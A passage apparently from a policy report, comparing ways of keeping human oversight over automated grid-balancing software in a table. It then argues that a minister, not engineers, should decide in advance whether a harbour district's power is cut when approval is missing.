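| Gate that defaults to inaction | Works only if the action can wait | Works if few actions need approval | A person may notice during the pause | Needs a safe fallback | Names an approver, who may lack information |
| Check at the point of effect | Milliseconds, by Das's estimate | Handles large numbers | Applies the existing rule, right or wrong | Can stop the software but not replace it | Shows which rule applied; someone must own the rule |
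| Agreed priorities, records and override | The rule is fast; the official is not | Handles large numbers; investigators sample the records | The official can act before an event, and others can learn after it | Gives someone the right to withdraw, not the means | Strong if outsiders can obtain the records |
| Support for overseers | Little help below several seconds | Modest gains | Best where people have time | Helps to preserve the necessary skills | Makes it fairer to hold overseers responsible |
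| Automated review with exceptions | Fast for routine actions, slow for exceptions | Good until exceptions surge | Misses whatever the checks do not flag | May weaken skills | Divided between reviewers and whoever designed the checks |
| Slowing or refusing automation | Creates time where the task allows | Reduces it, at a cost | Gives people time to investigate | Strongest if people keep doing the work | Leaves the decision with identifiable people |

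Most of these measures can work together. The harbour district could have a battery to allow time for a decision, a fixed list for failures too large for the battery, and an engineer who practises the slow decision every month. A check at the breaker could stop the balancing software from disconnecting any other district by mistake.

The proposals conflict over what should happen when approval is missing. Oktenli's gate and Das's strict mode stop the action, while Morrison and Whiteside let safety functions proceed without any check of authority. Stopping avoids a wrongful disconnection but puts the whole country at risk, while proceeding puts the risk on the harbour's residents. Engineers can build either design, but they should not choose for the district on their own. The minister can make that choice months before an emergency, when there is time to hear from the people who would lose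 power.
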